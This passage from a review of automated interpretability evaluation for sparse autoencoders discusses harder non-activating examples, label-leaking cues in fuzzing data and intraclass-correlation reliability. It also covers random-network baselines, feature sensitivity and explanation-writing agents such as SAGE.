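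Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ran one as a side experiment. They trained SAEs on a middle layer of each of eight models and sampled 100 features at random from each SAE. One language model wrote the explanations, and another judged from an explanation whether the feature fires on the last token of a passage. Each feature had up to 50 activating examples and 50 random non-activating ones. A harder version replaced the random examples with up to 50 in which a feature with a similar decoder direction fires and the tested feature doesn't. The average AUROCs with Qwen2.5-32B as explainer and Mistral Small as scorer were:

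| Subject model | Random non-activating examples | Harder non-activating examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 |

On the harder examples, the average score falls from 0.79 to 0.68, losing about 40% of its margin over chance. When the two language models swap roles, it falls from 0.76 to 0.68. The explanations still help, but much of the success on the easier test came from recognising the general kind of text.

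With random examples, Gemma-2-9B's features score 0.08 higher than GPT-2's, but with harder examples the two are level. The same happens when the language models swap roles. This may be because the Gemma SAE has nearly five times as many features as the GPT-2 SAE, so its features probably have closer neighbours, which makes the test harder. Scores on harder examples are therefore difficult to compare between SAEs of different sizes.

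Delisle and Tan's main experiment shows that the choice of test examples can also affect whether a new training method looks better. They removed the direction that accounts for most of the variation in a layer's activations, trained SAEs on what was left, and explained the 100 features whose removal damages the model most. With Mistral as explainer and random non-activating examples, the new method raised the score from 0.665 to 0.715 on GPT-2 and from 0.586 to 0.699 on Qwen-2.5-7B. With harder non-activating examples, the score barely changed, going from 0.629 to 0.619 on GPT-2 and from 0.625 to 0.621 on Qwen.

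Delphi users can get harder examples by setting the source of non-activating examples to "FAISS", which turns on the contrastive explainer's similarity search. In EleutherAI's sample code, the scorers take their non-activating examples from the same record. Like embedding scoring, the search depends mostly on a passage's topic, so it should work well for a feature about banking. For the "stop" feature, it may return passages about people refusing to give up, which don't contain the word, and miss the passages about buses.

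Harder examples help test whether an explanation is too broad, but they don't solve the base-rate problem, because they over-represent the cases that the explanation is likely to get wrong. Estimating how often it fails in ordinary text still takes a large random sample.

### Passing the test without the explanation

The way a program builds the examples can also give away the answers. Chen tested this by scoring examples with simple rules that use only facts about how the program built each example, such as which positions it marked, and not the explanation or the words of the text. A score that such a rule can match isn't, by itself, evidence that an explanation is good.

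Chen mainly uses fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random GPT-2 features. The data cover 1,001 runs, nearly all scored by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B, and a typical run has 20 activating and 5 non-activating examples. Neuronpedia stores the scorers' verdicts but not the marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the scoring code. To check them, Chen ran that code with the language model disconnected. It gave the same marks on every example and reproduced the stored order of the examples in every run.

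The table compares some of the rules with the language models that scored the same examples. The figures are balanced accuracies, except for the correlations in the last row.

| Examples | Rule | Rule's score | Language models' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 | Reject any example with the non-activating examples' number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 | Accept if the ninth token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
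| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 | Accept if the marks form one unbroken run | 0.924 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | Reject any example with the non-activating examples' number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Delphi, GPT-2 | Reject if position 24 has a mark | 0.978 | not tested |
| OpenAI's neuron simulations | Predict 1 throughout the first five passages in the file, 0 elsewhere | 0.227 | 0.160 |

#### The number of marks

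The counting rule relies on the mismatch mentioned earlier. Neuronpedia's program counts all active tokens to set the number of marks in non-activating examples, but it marks only the stronger ones in activating examples. On the GPT-2 features, activating examples have 1.9 marks on average and non-activating examples have 3.6.

Suppose a feature's activating examples contain 3.2 active tokens on average, one or two of which are strong enough to be marked. The program rounds 3.2 up and puts four marks in every non-activating example. A rule that rejects every example with exactly four marks then classifies all the non-activating examples correctly and fails only on activating examples that also have four. About 6% of the activating examples do, so the rule's balanced accuracy is (0.94 + 1)/2 = 0.97.

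The rule relies on the number four, which isn't available to a language model doing the scoring. A version without this number accepts every example that has fewer marks than the most heavily marked example in the run, and it scores 0.905. Chen then tested this version, unchanged, on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. This version compares all the examples in a run, while a scorer is given five at a time. The rule about an unbroken sequence of marks can be applied to a single example, and it scored 0.913 on the new features. On the 27 Gemma runs, the unbroken-sequence rule did worse than the language models (0.730 against 0.794), and the difference between the version that compares examples and the language models was too uncertain to show which did better.

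#### The position of the marks

Neuronpedia's GPT-2 examples are 17 tokens long, and the program cuts them so that the strongest activation falls in the middle. It is on the ninth token in 91% of activating examples. The program uses a random-number generator to place the marks in non-activating examples, but resets it to the same starting value each time, so the marks keep falling on the same few positions, which rarely include the ninth. If the positions were properly random, the rule about the ninth token would score 0.880 instead of 0.979. The centring would also affect simulation, because predicting 1 on the ninth token and 0 everywhere else gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations.

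Current delphi no longer centres its examples by default, but it has a similar flaw. In every non-activating example, it marks the token a quarter of the length back from the end, which for 32 tokens is position 32 − 8 = 24, counting from 0. Without centring, only 4.3% of activating examples have a mark there, so rejecting every example that has one scores (0.957 + 1)/2 = 0.978. Turning centring on removes this cue by putting the strongest activation at position 24 too, but delphi adds other marks in predictable places, and a rule based on one of those scores 0.994. Chen worked from a transcription of delphi's code and didn't test the older version behind Paulo and colleagues' published scores. Detection isn't affected, because it shows its scorer no marks.

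#### Strong passages and random ones

OpenAI's simulation data mix passages that strongly activate a neuron with random ones, and the files list the five strongest first. Chen found that a prediction based only on this order did better than GPT-4's simulations of 400 neurons. GPT-4 was not given the order. The result shows how much a simulation score depends on knowing which passages are active.

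Take two passages of four tokens, one with activations 0, 0, 4, 0 and one with all zeros. A simulator that predicts 1 for every token in the first passage and 0 for every token in the second has a correlation of 0.38 with the true activations, although it has no idea which token matters. Chen gives a formula that separates the two kinds of success:

$$r = r_b\,\hat\eta\,\eta + r_w\sqrt{(1-\hat\eta^2)(1-\eta^2)}$$

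Here *r*_w is the correlation after subtracting each passage's own average, and *r*_b is the correlation between the passages' average true and predicted activations. η is the correlation from predicting each passage's true average for all its tokens (0.38 in the example), and η̂ is the same quantity for the predicted activations. For OpenAI's 400 neurons, η averages 0.288, well above GPT-4's 0.160. An explanation deserves credit for finding the right passages, since a good one should, but the overall correlation doesn't show how much of it comes from finding them.

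### Whether the scorers used these cues

A simple rule can exploit a cue that a language model doesn't use. To test whether Llama 3.1 70B used the marks as such a cue, Chen gave each non-activating example the marks of an activating example of the same length, leaving the text, the explanation and the order unchanged. The counting and ninth-token rules fell to chance (0.50 and 0.49), while Llama's score changed by −0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.005 to 0.003. Llama's answers had evidently depended on which words were marked rather than on the number of marks.

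Paulo and colleagues' results also suggest that the scorer doesn't rely on the marks. If it did, it would do well even with an irrelevant explanation, but random explanations had a median fuzzing score of 0.51 in their tests.

The evidence on Gemini 2.0 Flash is less reassuring. In the same run, it accepted activating examples 24 percentage points less often when the ninth token was unmarked. Such examples may just be harder, but Llama's acceptance rate on them fell by only about 4 points. Google has since retired Gemini 2.0 Flash, so Chen repeated the matched-marks test with Gemma 3 27B. Gemma's score rose by 0.028 when the cues were removed, though a quarter of its replies were unusable.

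Chen also asked whether the cues change comparisons between SAEs. The one available case is the gap between the 131k and 16k Gemma SAEs, where the larger one had a published lead of 0.03 on fuzzing. The counting rule scores 0.028 lower on the larger SAE, so a scorer that followed it would have shrunk the lead. Matching the marks changed the gap by only 0.004. Chen therefore found no sign that the marks had distorted the published order. But Chen's own run didn't reproduce that order. With the original marks, the larger SAE scored 0.025 lower, and the interval around that difference includes zero.

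There is less evidence on how the choice of examples affects rankings of individual features. Chen used Jev, a commercial model that picks from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text, to simulate 49 features on Neuronpedia's centred examples and on new passages cut at random points. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.73, and a test for harm to the ranking found none. But the test also found no harm in any of 200 trials in which Chen deliberately planted a centring cue. The planted cue raised the scores without changing their order much, so it is unknown whether the test would detect a real reordering.

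Jev's average score was 0.48 on the centred examples and 0.33 on the new passages. A further experiment traced the difference to length. Shortening the examples from 64 tokens to 17 raised the score by 0.084, while centring lowered it by 0.006. Two papers that cut their examples to different lengths could therefore report quite different simulation scores for equally good explanations.

### Scoring the same feature again

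Chen's rules look for flaws that are the same in every run. Van der Ben and colleagues studied the opposite problem, which is how much a feature's score changes when someone repeats the test under slightly different conditions. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with about 250 features per experiment, and four measures: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Gemini Flash did all the scoring. They varied four things, one at a time:

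- the text collection (the Pile, web text from C4, Wikipedia or GitHub code)
- the random draw of activating examples
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording of the explanation

#### The intraclass correlation

Their main statistic, which also gave the earlier figures for paraphrased explanations, is the intraclass correlation (ICC):

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

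The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) compares how much scores vary between features with how much a single feature's score varies when the conditions change. An ICC of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, and 0 means that a feature's score under one condition doesn't help predict its score under another. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and values of 0.75 or higher good.

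Here are two invented cases with three features and two draws:

| | First draw | Second draw, case 1 | Second draw, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Feature B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Feature C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In case 1, the features keep their order and the gaps between them. The estimated variance is 0.0375 between features and 0.005 within them, so the ICC is 0.0375/0.0425 = 0.88. In case 2, feature A goes from best to worst and the estimated ICC is −0.38. An estimate can be negative because the calculation subtracts the noise expected in the feature averages. The averages are the same in both cases, so reporting only the averages would hide the difference.

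#### What they found

The estimates for the two models, with Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second, were:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
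| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Detection is the most consistent measure overall. It is consistent when the explainer or the wording changes, but its consistency is poor across text collections and across draws. Fuzzing is below 0.5 in every row, though it is more consistent across draws than the other three measures.

Scores can reasonably differ between text collections, because a feature that responds to legal language may be easier to explain from one collection than from another. But scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. The ten features with the best simulation scores on each collection overlapped by less than the 0.4 of a feature expected by chance among 250 features. Simulation, detection and purity scores disagreed about as much between different samples from a single collection as they did between collections.

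Average scores showed little of this variation. On Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four collections. Comparing the explanations didn't reveal the problem either, because they stayed similar in meaning while their scores changed.

Delphi's scores are probably more stable across draws than those Van der Ben and colleagues measured. They took 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each collection, or 320,000 tokens, while delphi recommends 10 million. Requiring ten activating examples would have excluded about half of their Apertus features, whereas delphi's usual test has 100 activating and 100 non-activating examples. With a sample that size, a score of 0.76 has a random error of about 0.03, while detection scores in Paulo and colleagues' tests have a standard deviation of roughly 0.16 between features. If a new draw changed only the test examples,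 the ICC would therefore be above 0.9. But a new draw could also give the explainer different examples and so change the explanation, and no one has published the same reliability test for delphi's standard settings.

#### Pipeline and architecture

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three SAE designs for each model. For simulation on Pythia, the design accounted for less than 7% of the variance in scores, while the draw of examples accounted for 59%. The design's share was largest for detection on Apertus, at 11%, but the text collection accounted for 50% there. For every measure on both models, the four pipeline choices together accounted for more of the variance than the design did.

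This is a serious problem for anyone who compares scores from different papers. It matters less when one team runs two SAEs through the same pipeline. The share of variance describes single features, and noise from random draws mostly averages out over 250 of them. If the errors are independent, the average has about a sixteenth as much noise as one feature's score. A small share of variance from the design can also mean that the three designs are about equally interpretable.

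Even within one pipeline, the choice of measure affects the result. On Pythia, the average simulation scores of two of the designs differed by 0.44 standard deviations. Their fuzzing scores differed by 0.01, and their purity scores by 0.10.

### Unreliable, yet in agreement with people

Fuzzing had the highest correlation with human ratings of all Paulo and colleagues' tests, at 0.69, but it was the least reliable measure in van der Ben and colleagues' study. The correlation with human ratings is evidence of validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to. Van der Ben and colleagues say they tested only reliability, which is whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated.

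The two properties are related, because random error in a measurement also weakens its correlation with other measurements. If the errors are independent, the correlation can't exceed the square root of the reliability. With fuzzing's ICC of 0.27 for changes of wording, the limit would be 0.52, well below the 0.69 found in the comparison with people. So the variation that van der Ben and colleagues measured can't have acted as random error in that comparison.

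One reason is that the people and the scorer read the same wording. If a paraphrase makes an explanation vaguer, both may mark it down and still agree. In the human comparison, the score applies to one particular explanation. Van der Ben and colleagues treat it as a score for the feature, so any effect of the wording counts as error. Their token-by-token version of fuzzing also differs from delphi's. Chen's results suggest that fuzzing is fairly repeatable when the explanation and text stay fixed, since Llama's scores for the same features before and after the change of marks had a Spearman correlation of 0.95.

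A fuzzing score is therefore better evidence about a specific wording of an explanation than about how interpretable the feature is. Researchers can use it to compare two explanations of the same feature, ideally on the same test examples. To find the most interpretable features in an SAE, they should first average each feature's scores over several draws of test examples and several wordings of the explanation.

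A measure can also be reliable without being valid, so both need to be checked. Chen's counting rule, for example, would give the same score every time, whatever the explanation. Chen also points out that van der Ben and colleagues' design can't detect a cue that is present under every condition, because such a cue adds no variation.

### What the two papers propose

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check for anyone who wants to use scores to compare SAEs. The user repeats the scoring with several random draws and calculates the ICC, which should be at least 0.5. The overlap between the sets of top features should also be at least twice what chance predicts. None of the four measures reached an ICC of 0.5 across draws in their own experiments. They also ask papers to report:

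- the text collection, with its size and type
- how many activating examples they used and how they chose them
- the number of independent draws
- the explainer's name and version
- at least one measure of stability

The list leaves out the scorer and the source of the non-activating examples, both of which affect the score. Van der Ben and colleagues used the same scorer throughout, but Paulo and colleagues' scores rose by up to 0.06 with a larger one. Changing the source of the non-activating examples changed Delisle and Tan's results by about 0.1.

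Chen proposes that benchmarks cut passages at random points, so that the strongest activation can fall anywhere, and that the marks in non-activating examples follow the same pattern as those in activating ones. Chen also proposes reporting how much of each simulation score comes from within passages. For Jev on the new passages, that part is 0.285 of the total of 0.331. When recomputing activations, Chen recommends putting the start-of-text marker before each passage. Chen's recomputed GPT-2 activations had a median correlation of 0.98 with Neuronpedia's when the marker was included and 0.08 when it was not.

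Chen also wants every score reported beside the best result from a rule that ignores the explanation. A score would then count as evidence only if the scorer beats that rule with the real explanation but not with a shuffled one. This standard is strict for existing fuzzing data, because Llama scored below the counting rule even though it seems to have ignored the number of marks. For new tests, matching the marks is simpler, since it reduces the rules based on marks to chance and the scorer only has to beat 0.5.

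Most of this costs little. The simple rules need no language model, and matching the marks takes no extra prompts. At Paulo and colleagues' 2024 prices for Llama 3.1 70B, detection on 500 features with 200 examples each costs about $6, so repeating it over five draws of examples would cost about $30.

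## Whether a high score shows a good explanation or a meaningful feature

A detection or fuzzing score measures how good one explanation of a feature is, but people often treat it as a measure of the feature itself, or even of the language model. The explanation can be accurate even when the feature reflects nothing the model learned in training, or bad even when the feature is sensible. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by comparing scores with random baselines and by scoring features without using explanations.

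### Four random baselines

The literature contains four baselines with similar names. Each one randomises something different:

| Baseline | Explanation | SAE | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled explanation | written for another feature | trained | trained |
| Random SAE | written for the feature | random | trained |
| SAE on a random network | written for the feature | trained | random |
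| Partly frozen SAE | written for the feature | part random, part trained | trained |

The first two baselines come from Paulo and colleagues, who report median fuzzing scores of 0.51 for shuffled explanations and 0.55 for random SAEs, compared with 0.76 for the trained Gemma SAE. A high score therefore requires a trained SAE and an explanation that fits the feature, but neither baseline shows whether it also requires a trained language model.

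### Features from a network that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. They used five models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and randomised each in three ways. One version has the weights Pythia had before its first training step. Another has new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The third is like the second but keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. They then used EleutherAI's code to explain and score 100 features from each SAE, with Llama 3.1 70B for both steps.

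On Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing results for the trained and random networks overlap. In the smallest models the trained network does better, which agrees with the clear gap Bricken and colleagues found in a one-layer model. For two of the models, the team also trained the SAEs on ten times as much text and got similar results.

In a further control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token occurred. Scores fell to about chance, even though a random network with consistent token vectors yields features that are easy to explain. The high scores therefore depend on consistent token vectors and don't require trained weights.

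This may be because random layers preserve sparse structure in their input. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse mixture of directions, *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is mostly zeros. A random matrix *W* turns it into *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. This changes the directions but leaves *z* the same, so an SAE has as much structure to find as before. In toy experiments, small random networks with nonlinear steps also preserved this structure and may have added to it. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving or adding structure matters more in Pythia.

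The features themselves are mostly dull. In untrained Pythia-6.9B, the strongest examples of one feature all fire on "trainers", those of another on "papers", and those of a third on "Fest". To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated each feature's token entropy,

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

where *p*ₜ is the share of the feature's activation, across its strongest examples, that falls on token *t*. A feature that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that spreads its activation evenly over 20 tokens has an entropy of ln 20, or 3.0. In trained models, the average entropy rises from layer to layer. In random models it tends to be lower, and the features don't become more complex in later layers. On Pythia-6.9B, only the trained network has features that combine high entropy with high fuzzing scores.

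The scores can still be correct. "The word 'papers'" accurately explains a feature that fires on "papers", so it should score well. But a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found something the model learned to compute. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report a random-network baseline and some measure of how abstract the features are. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

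Token entropy is only a rough measure of how much a feature depends on context. The "stop" feature has zero entropy because it fires on a single word, but whether it fires also depends on the word before. EleutherAI's filter for context-free features would separate it from the "papers" feature, which does not depend on context.

### Freezing part of the autoencoder

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. One baseline fixes the decoder directions at random values, and another does the same with the encoder directions. A third lets the decoder directions move during training but keeps their cosine similarity to their random starting values at 0.8 or higher.

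The paper's interpretability score works much like detection scoring. GPT-4o mini writes an explanation from up to 15 of a feature's strongest examples, then uses it to tell 50 texts that activate the feature from 50 random ones. On 200 features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary SAE averaged 0.90, and the SAE whose decoder stayed near its random starting values averaged 0.88 (0.87 in the paper's abstract). If scores vary between features as much as they did in Paulo and colleagues' results, the difference between the two averages has a margin of error of about 0.03.

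Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a high score doesn't guarantee that features are meaningful. They calculate a chance below 1 in 10³¹⁵ that a given concept's direction lies within the permitted distance of any of the 73,728 random starting points.

The constraint still leaves a feature free to move a long way towards a concept, even if it can't line up with it exactly. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept at right angles to that starting direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

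A more direct problem with applying the result to detection scores is that detection tests when a feature fires, which depends on the encoder, and the encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7, so the score distinguished a random encoder from a trained one. But the score hardly depends on the decoder, which matters because people rely on the decoder directions when they use SAE features to steer a model or trace a circuit.

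Results on the paper's other measures are mixed. Its headline figures use the best baseline on each measure. Ordinary SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons across baselines, layers and models. They were significantly better at picking out a known concept with one feature in 21 of 30, and at editing facts in the model in 20 of 30. There is no significance test for the interpretability score, which the team measured only once.

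An experiment with artificial data gives stronger evidence against SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others. Three of four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. We have no such list of correct directions for real language models. Agreement between SAEs can't simply replace it, because SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learn different features.

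### Scoring a feature without explaining it

Paulo and Belrose took the explanation out of the test. In their main method, intruder detection, a person or a language model sees five 32-token texts. Four activate the feature at similar strengths, because they come from the same activation decile. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. The usual brackets mark the active tokens in the four texts and random tokens in the intruder. The task is to pick the intruder, and guessing succeeds 20% of the time. (The program matches the number of marks only on average, so counting marks could help a little here too.)

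Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features from SAEs on SmolLM2-135M. People found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time when the texts came from the highest deciles. A third of the features scored over 80%, and one in seven scored under 30%. The table shows how closely other scores for the same features track the human results:

| Score | Correlation with human intruder detection |
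|---|---|
| Intruder detection, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 |
| Intruder detection, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.83 |
| Intruder detection, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Intruder detection, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |
| Detection | 0.50 |
| Example embedding | 0.48 |

The comparison favours intruder detection because the models did the same task as the people in that method. The human scores are also rough, since with 15 sets of texts per feature and 65% accuracy, one feature's score has a standard error of about 0.12. Still, two people who tried a smaller group of 40 features agreed with each other at 0.87, which is encouraging given how few sets of texts they saw.

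Example embedding needs no large language model. A small embedding model compares a text *q* with a set of activating examples *E*⁺ and a set of non-activating ones *E*⁻:

$$\Delta(q) = \operatorname*{mean}_{e \in E^+} \cos(q,e) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{e \in E^-} \cos(q,e)$$

If an activating text has an average similarity of 0.5 to other activating texts and 0.2 to non-activating texts, its difference is 0.3. A non-activating text might have a difference of −0.05. The score is the AUROC of these differences. The correlation of 0.48 comes from the July 2025 version of the work, which used an off-the-shelf model with 22 million parameters. Like the older embedding score, this score mostly reflects the topic of a passage.

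Both methods separate the quality of an explanation from the meaningfulness of the feature, which the usual pipeline mixes together. The food feature described earlier got very different fuzzing scores with its two explanations, but intruder detection would give it a single score. If a feature scores well on intruder detection and badly on fuzzing, the explanation is probably the problem. If it scores badly on both, a better explainer probably won't help, unless the feature depends on context that doesn't fit in 32 tokens.

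Paulo and Belrose also ran a version in which all five texts activate the feature but one comes from a different decile. If features were either on or off and had a single meaning, Llama 3.1 70B should have identified the odd text about 20% of the time. It was right 51% of the time when one text from the lowest decile was placed among four from the highest, but only about 13% of the time when one from the highest was placed among four from the lowest. Strong examples evidently share something that weak ones lack, and an explanation that scores well at predicting whether a feature activates may not mention it.

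Removing the explanation doesn't solve the problem of random networks. If four texts are about "trainers" and a fifth doesn't contain the word, the fifth is easy to pick out, so a feature from an untrained model would probably score well. The test also doesn't show whether a feature fires on *all* the text that resembles its examples.

### Features that fire on only some of the right text

That last property is called sensitivity. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines it as the probability that a feature fires on text similar to its activating examples. The paper's program gives 15 short activating examples to GPT-4.1 mini, which writes ten new texts of the same kind. The score is the share of those texts that activate the feature.

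Suppose a feature fires on half of all passages about watermelons, with no visible rule for which half. In a detection test, every activating example would mention watermelons and random text almost never would, so the explanation "watermelons" would score close to 1, even though the feature's sensitivity would be only 0.5. The broad explanation of the "stop" feature fails in a similar way, but a better wording exists for that feature. No short explanation would fix the problem for the watermelon feature, because the problem is in the feature itself.

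Some features have high interpretability scores but low sensitivity, though they seem to be a minority. Tian and colleagues studied 2,061 features from an SAE with about a million features on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Across all the features studied, the two measures had a correlation of only 0.24.

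Poor writing by GPT-4.1 mini doesn't explain why some of its texts failed to activate highly interpretable features. In a blind test, people rated 79% of 62 such texts "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the feature. People could still miss a difference that affects the language model. One known cause of such failures is feature absorption, in which a general feature, such as one for mathematics, doesn't activate on algebra because a more specific feature activates instead.

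Average sensitivity falls as SAEs grow, from between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. Paulo and colleagues had found slightly higher fuzzing scores for larger SAEs, so a developer who looked only at fuzzing could mistake a decline for an improvement. The sensitivity averages leave out rare features and those that stop firing when the program shortens their examples. These exclusions remove 51% of features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger, so they may well hide part of the decline.

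Tian and colleagues also tried adding automatic explanations to the writing prompt, but the resulting texts activated the features less often. After reading samples, they attributed this to explanations that were too general.

### Careful explanations with low scores

Parkhamchuk and Payne judged explanations directly. They read delphi's explanations of the first 50 features in a 16k SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and compared each with one written by a person. An explanation had to cover most of the activations, be short, survive attempts to break it, have clear limits, and mention any clear effect on the output. By these criteria, 19 of the 50 failed:

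| Problem | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Describes the input of what seems to be an output feature | 7 |
| Wrong | 2 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |

With 50 features, the true failure rate could be from about 26% to 52%. The rate also depends on what one wants from an explanation. Delphi's standard explainer isn't meant to describe effects on the output, and the three unclear explanations were technically correct. One of them used 89 words to list days of the week and time ranges, while the human version used 14. Judged only on whether they describe the right input text, 9 of the 50 explanations failed. One of these described "short substrings" when the feature fires on tokens that end in "u".

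Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to fix such problems. It could write texts to test a hypothesis, look up promoted tokens, turn the feature up, and score its own drafts, at a cost of $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. They also had interpretability researchers write explanations with Neuronpedia's tools. The average scores on 27 features were:

| Explanation by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
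|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

The experts' result is surprising because the human explanations in Paulo and colleagues' study did at least as well as those of the best models. The experts here wrote a different kind of explanation, one that covered exceptions, limits and effects on the output.

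Parkhamchuk and Payne consider two possible causes. Many features may have no clean one-sentence explanation, which would limit the score any method could reach. Alternatively, the scorer may give careful explanations lower scores because they are hard for it to apply. Parkhamchuk and Payne call their results weak evidence for the first cause.

The scorer seems the more likely cause of the low score. For one feature, delphi's explanation was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's explanation covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. A scorer that applied both literally would accept the same texts under each, except that under the expert's it would also accept texts that contain "thus far" or "to date" but not "so far". Random text seldom contains those phrases, so this difference could hardly lower the score by more than a point or two. The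 expert's explanation scored 38.5 points lower than delphi's, so the scorer must have misapplied it.

The breakdown by type of feature tells a similar story. Parkhamchuk and Payne grouped the features by the share of activation that falls on the single most common token:

| Share on the most common token | Features | Human experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 70.0% | 91.6% | 89.5% |
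| 20% to 50% | 12 | 70.2% | 83.1% | 87.2% |
| 10% to 20% | 5 | 67.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% |
| Under 10% | 5 | 59.5% | 74.2% | 76.2% |

Scores fall from top to bottom in every column, as they would if diffuse features were hard to explain. But in the top row, where the other methods show that short explanations can reach about 90%, the experts still score 20 points lower, and the features can't be the reason for that gap. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one beat both delphi and the agent, so higher scores were possible than either had achieved.

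Another possible bias is that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automatic explanations and scored all of them, and its own phrasing may be easier for it to apply. Having people do the detection task with the experts' explanations would help settle the matter, as would running intruder detection on the same 27 features.

The scores affected the agent's behaviour. On one feature, it tested four theories and then tried 45 rewordings of its explanation to gain 2 percentage points. It rarely used the tool for turning features up, because describing a feature's effect doesn't raise a detection score. As its developers revised its instructions, its explanations came to resemble delphi's.

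Parkhamchuk and Payne cite Tian and colleagues for the claim that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity. That overstates the finding, since only 6% of the highly interpretable features had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less.

### An agent with a different score

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a similar agent, *SAGE*, and got much better results. SAGE starts with four rival explanations of a feature, based on the ten examples that activate it most strongly. For each explanation, it writes a text that should activate the feature, runs the text through the model and reads the activation. It then accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or tries another text, and finally combines the explanations that remain.

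Neuronpedia's method explained one Qwen3-4B feature as negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the explanation to "can't". For a Gemma feature for locks in computer code, SAGE checked that text about a man turning the lock on a door did not activate the feature.

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on ten features in each of four layers of three models, using GPT-5 to write the explanations for both. Averaged over the twelve layers, generative accuracy, the main measure in the SAEExplainer study, was 0.59 with SAGE and 0.30 with Neuronpedia's method. Predictive accuracy, which measures how well the explanation predicts activations on existing text, differed less, at 0.71 with SAGE and 0.64 with Neuronpedia's method.

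SAGE writes and tests text much as generative accuracy scoring does, so it has an advantage on that score. The contrast with Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent is still informative, because testing a hypothesis mostly makes an explanation more precise, and precision does little to raise detection scores when the test uses random text. The two projects also used different models and baselines, which could account for some of the contrast. SAGE's explanations aren't easy to read, either. The one for "can't" includes the phrase "orthography/punctuation/newline robust", and would probably have failed Parkhamchuk and Payne's test for clarity.

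### Which features an average should count

An SAE's average score usually weights every sampled feature equally. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, object that some features matter much more than others. They propose judging an SAE by whether its features together form "atomic interpretable units", meaning that each feature stands for one concept and each concept has one feature. From this they derive five requirements: no duplicate features, no missing concepts, one meaning per feature, no features that never fire, and few active features at a time.

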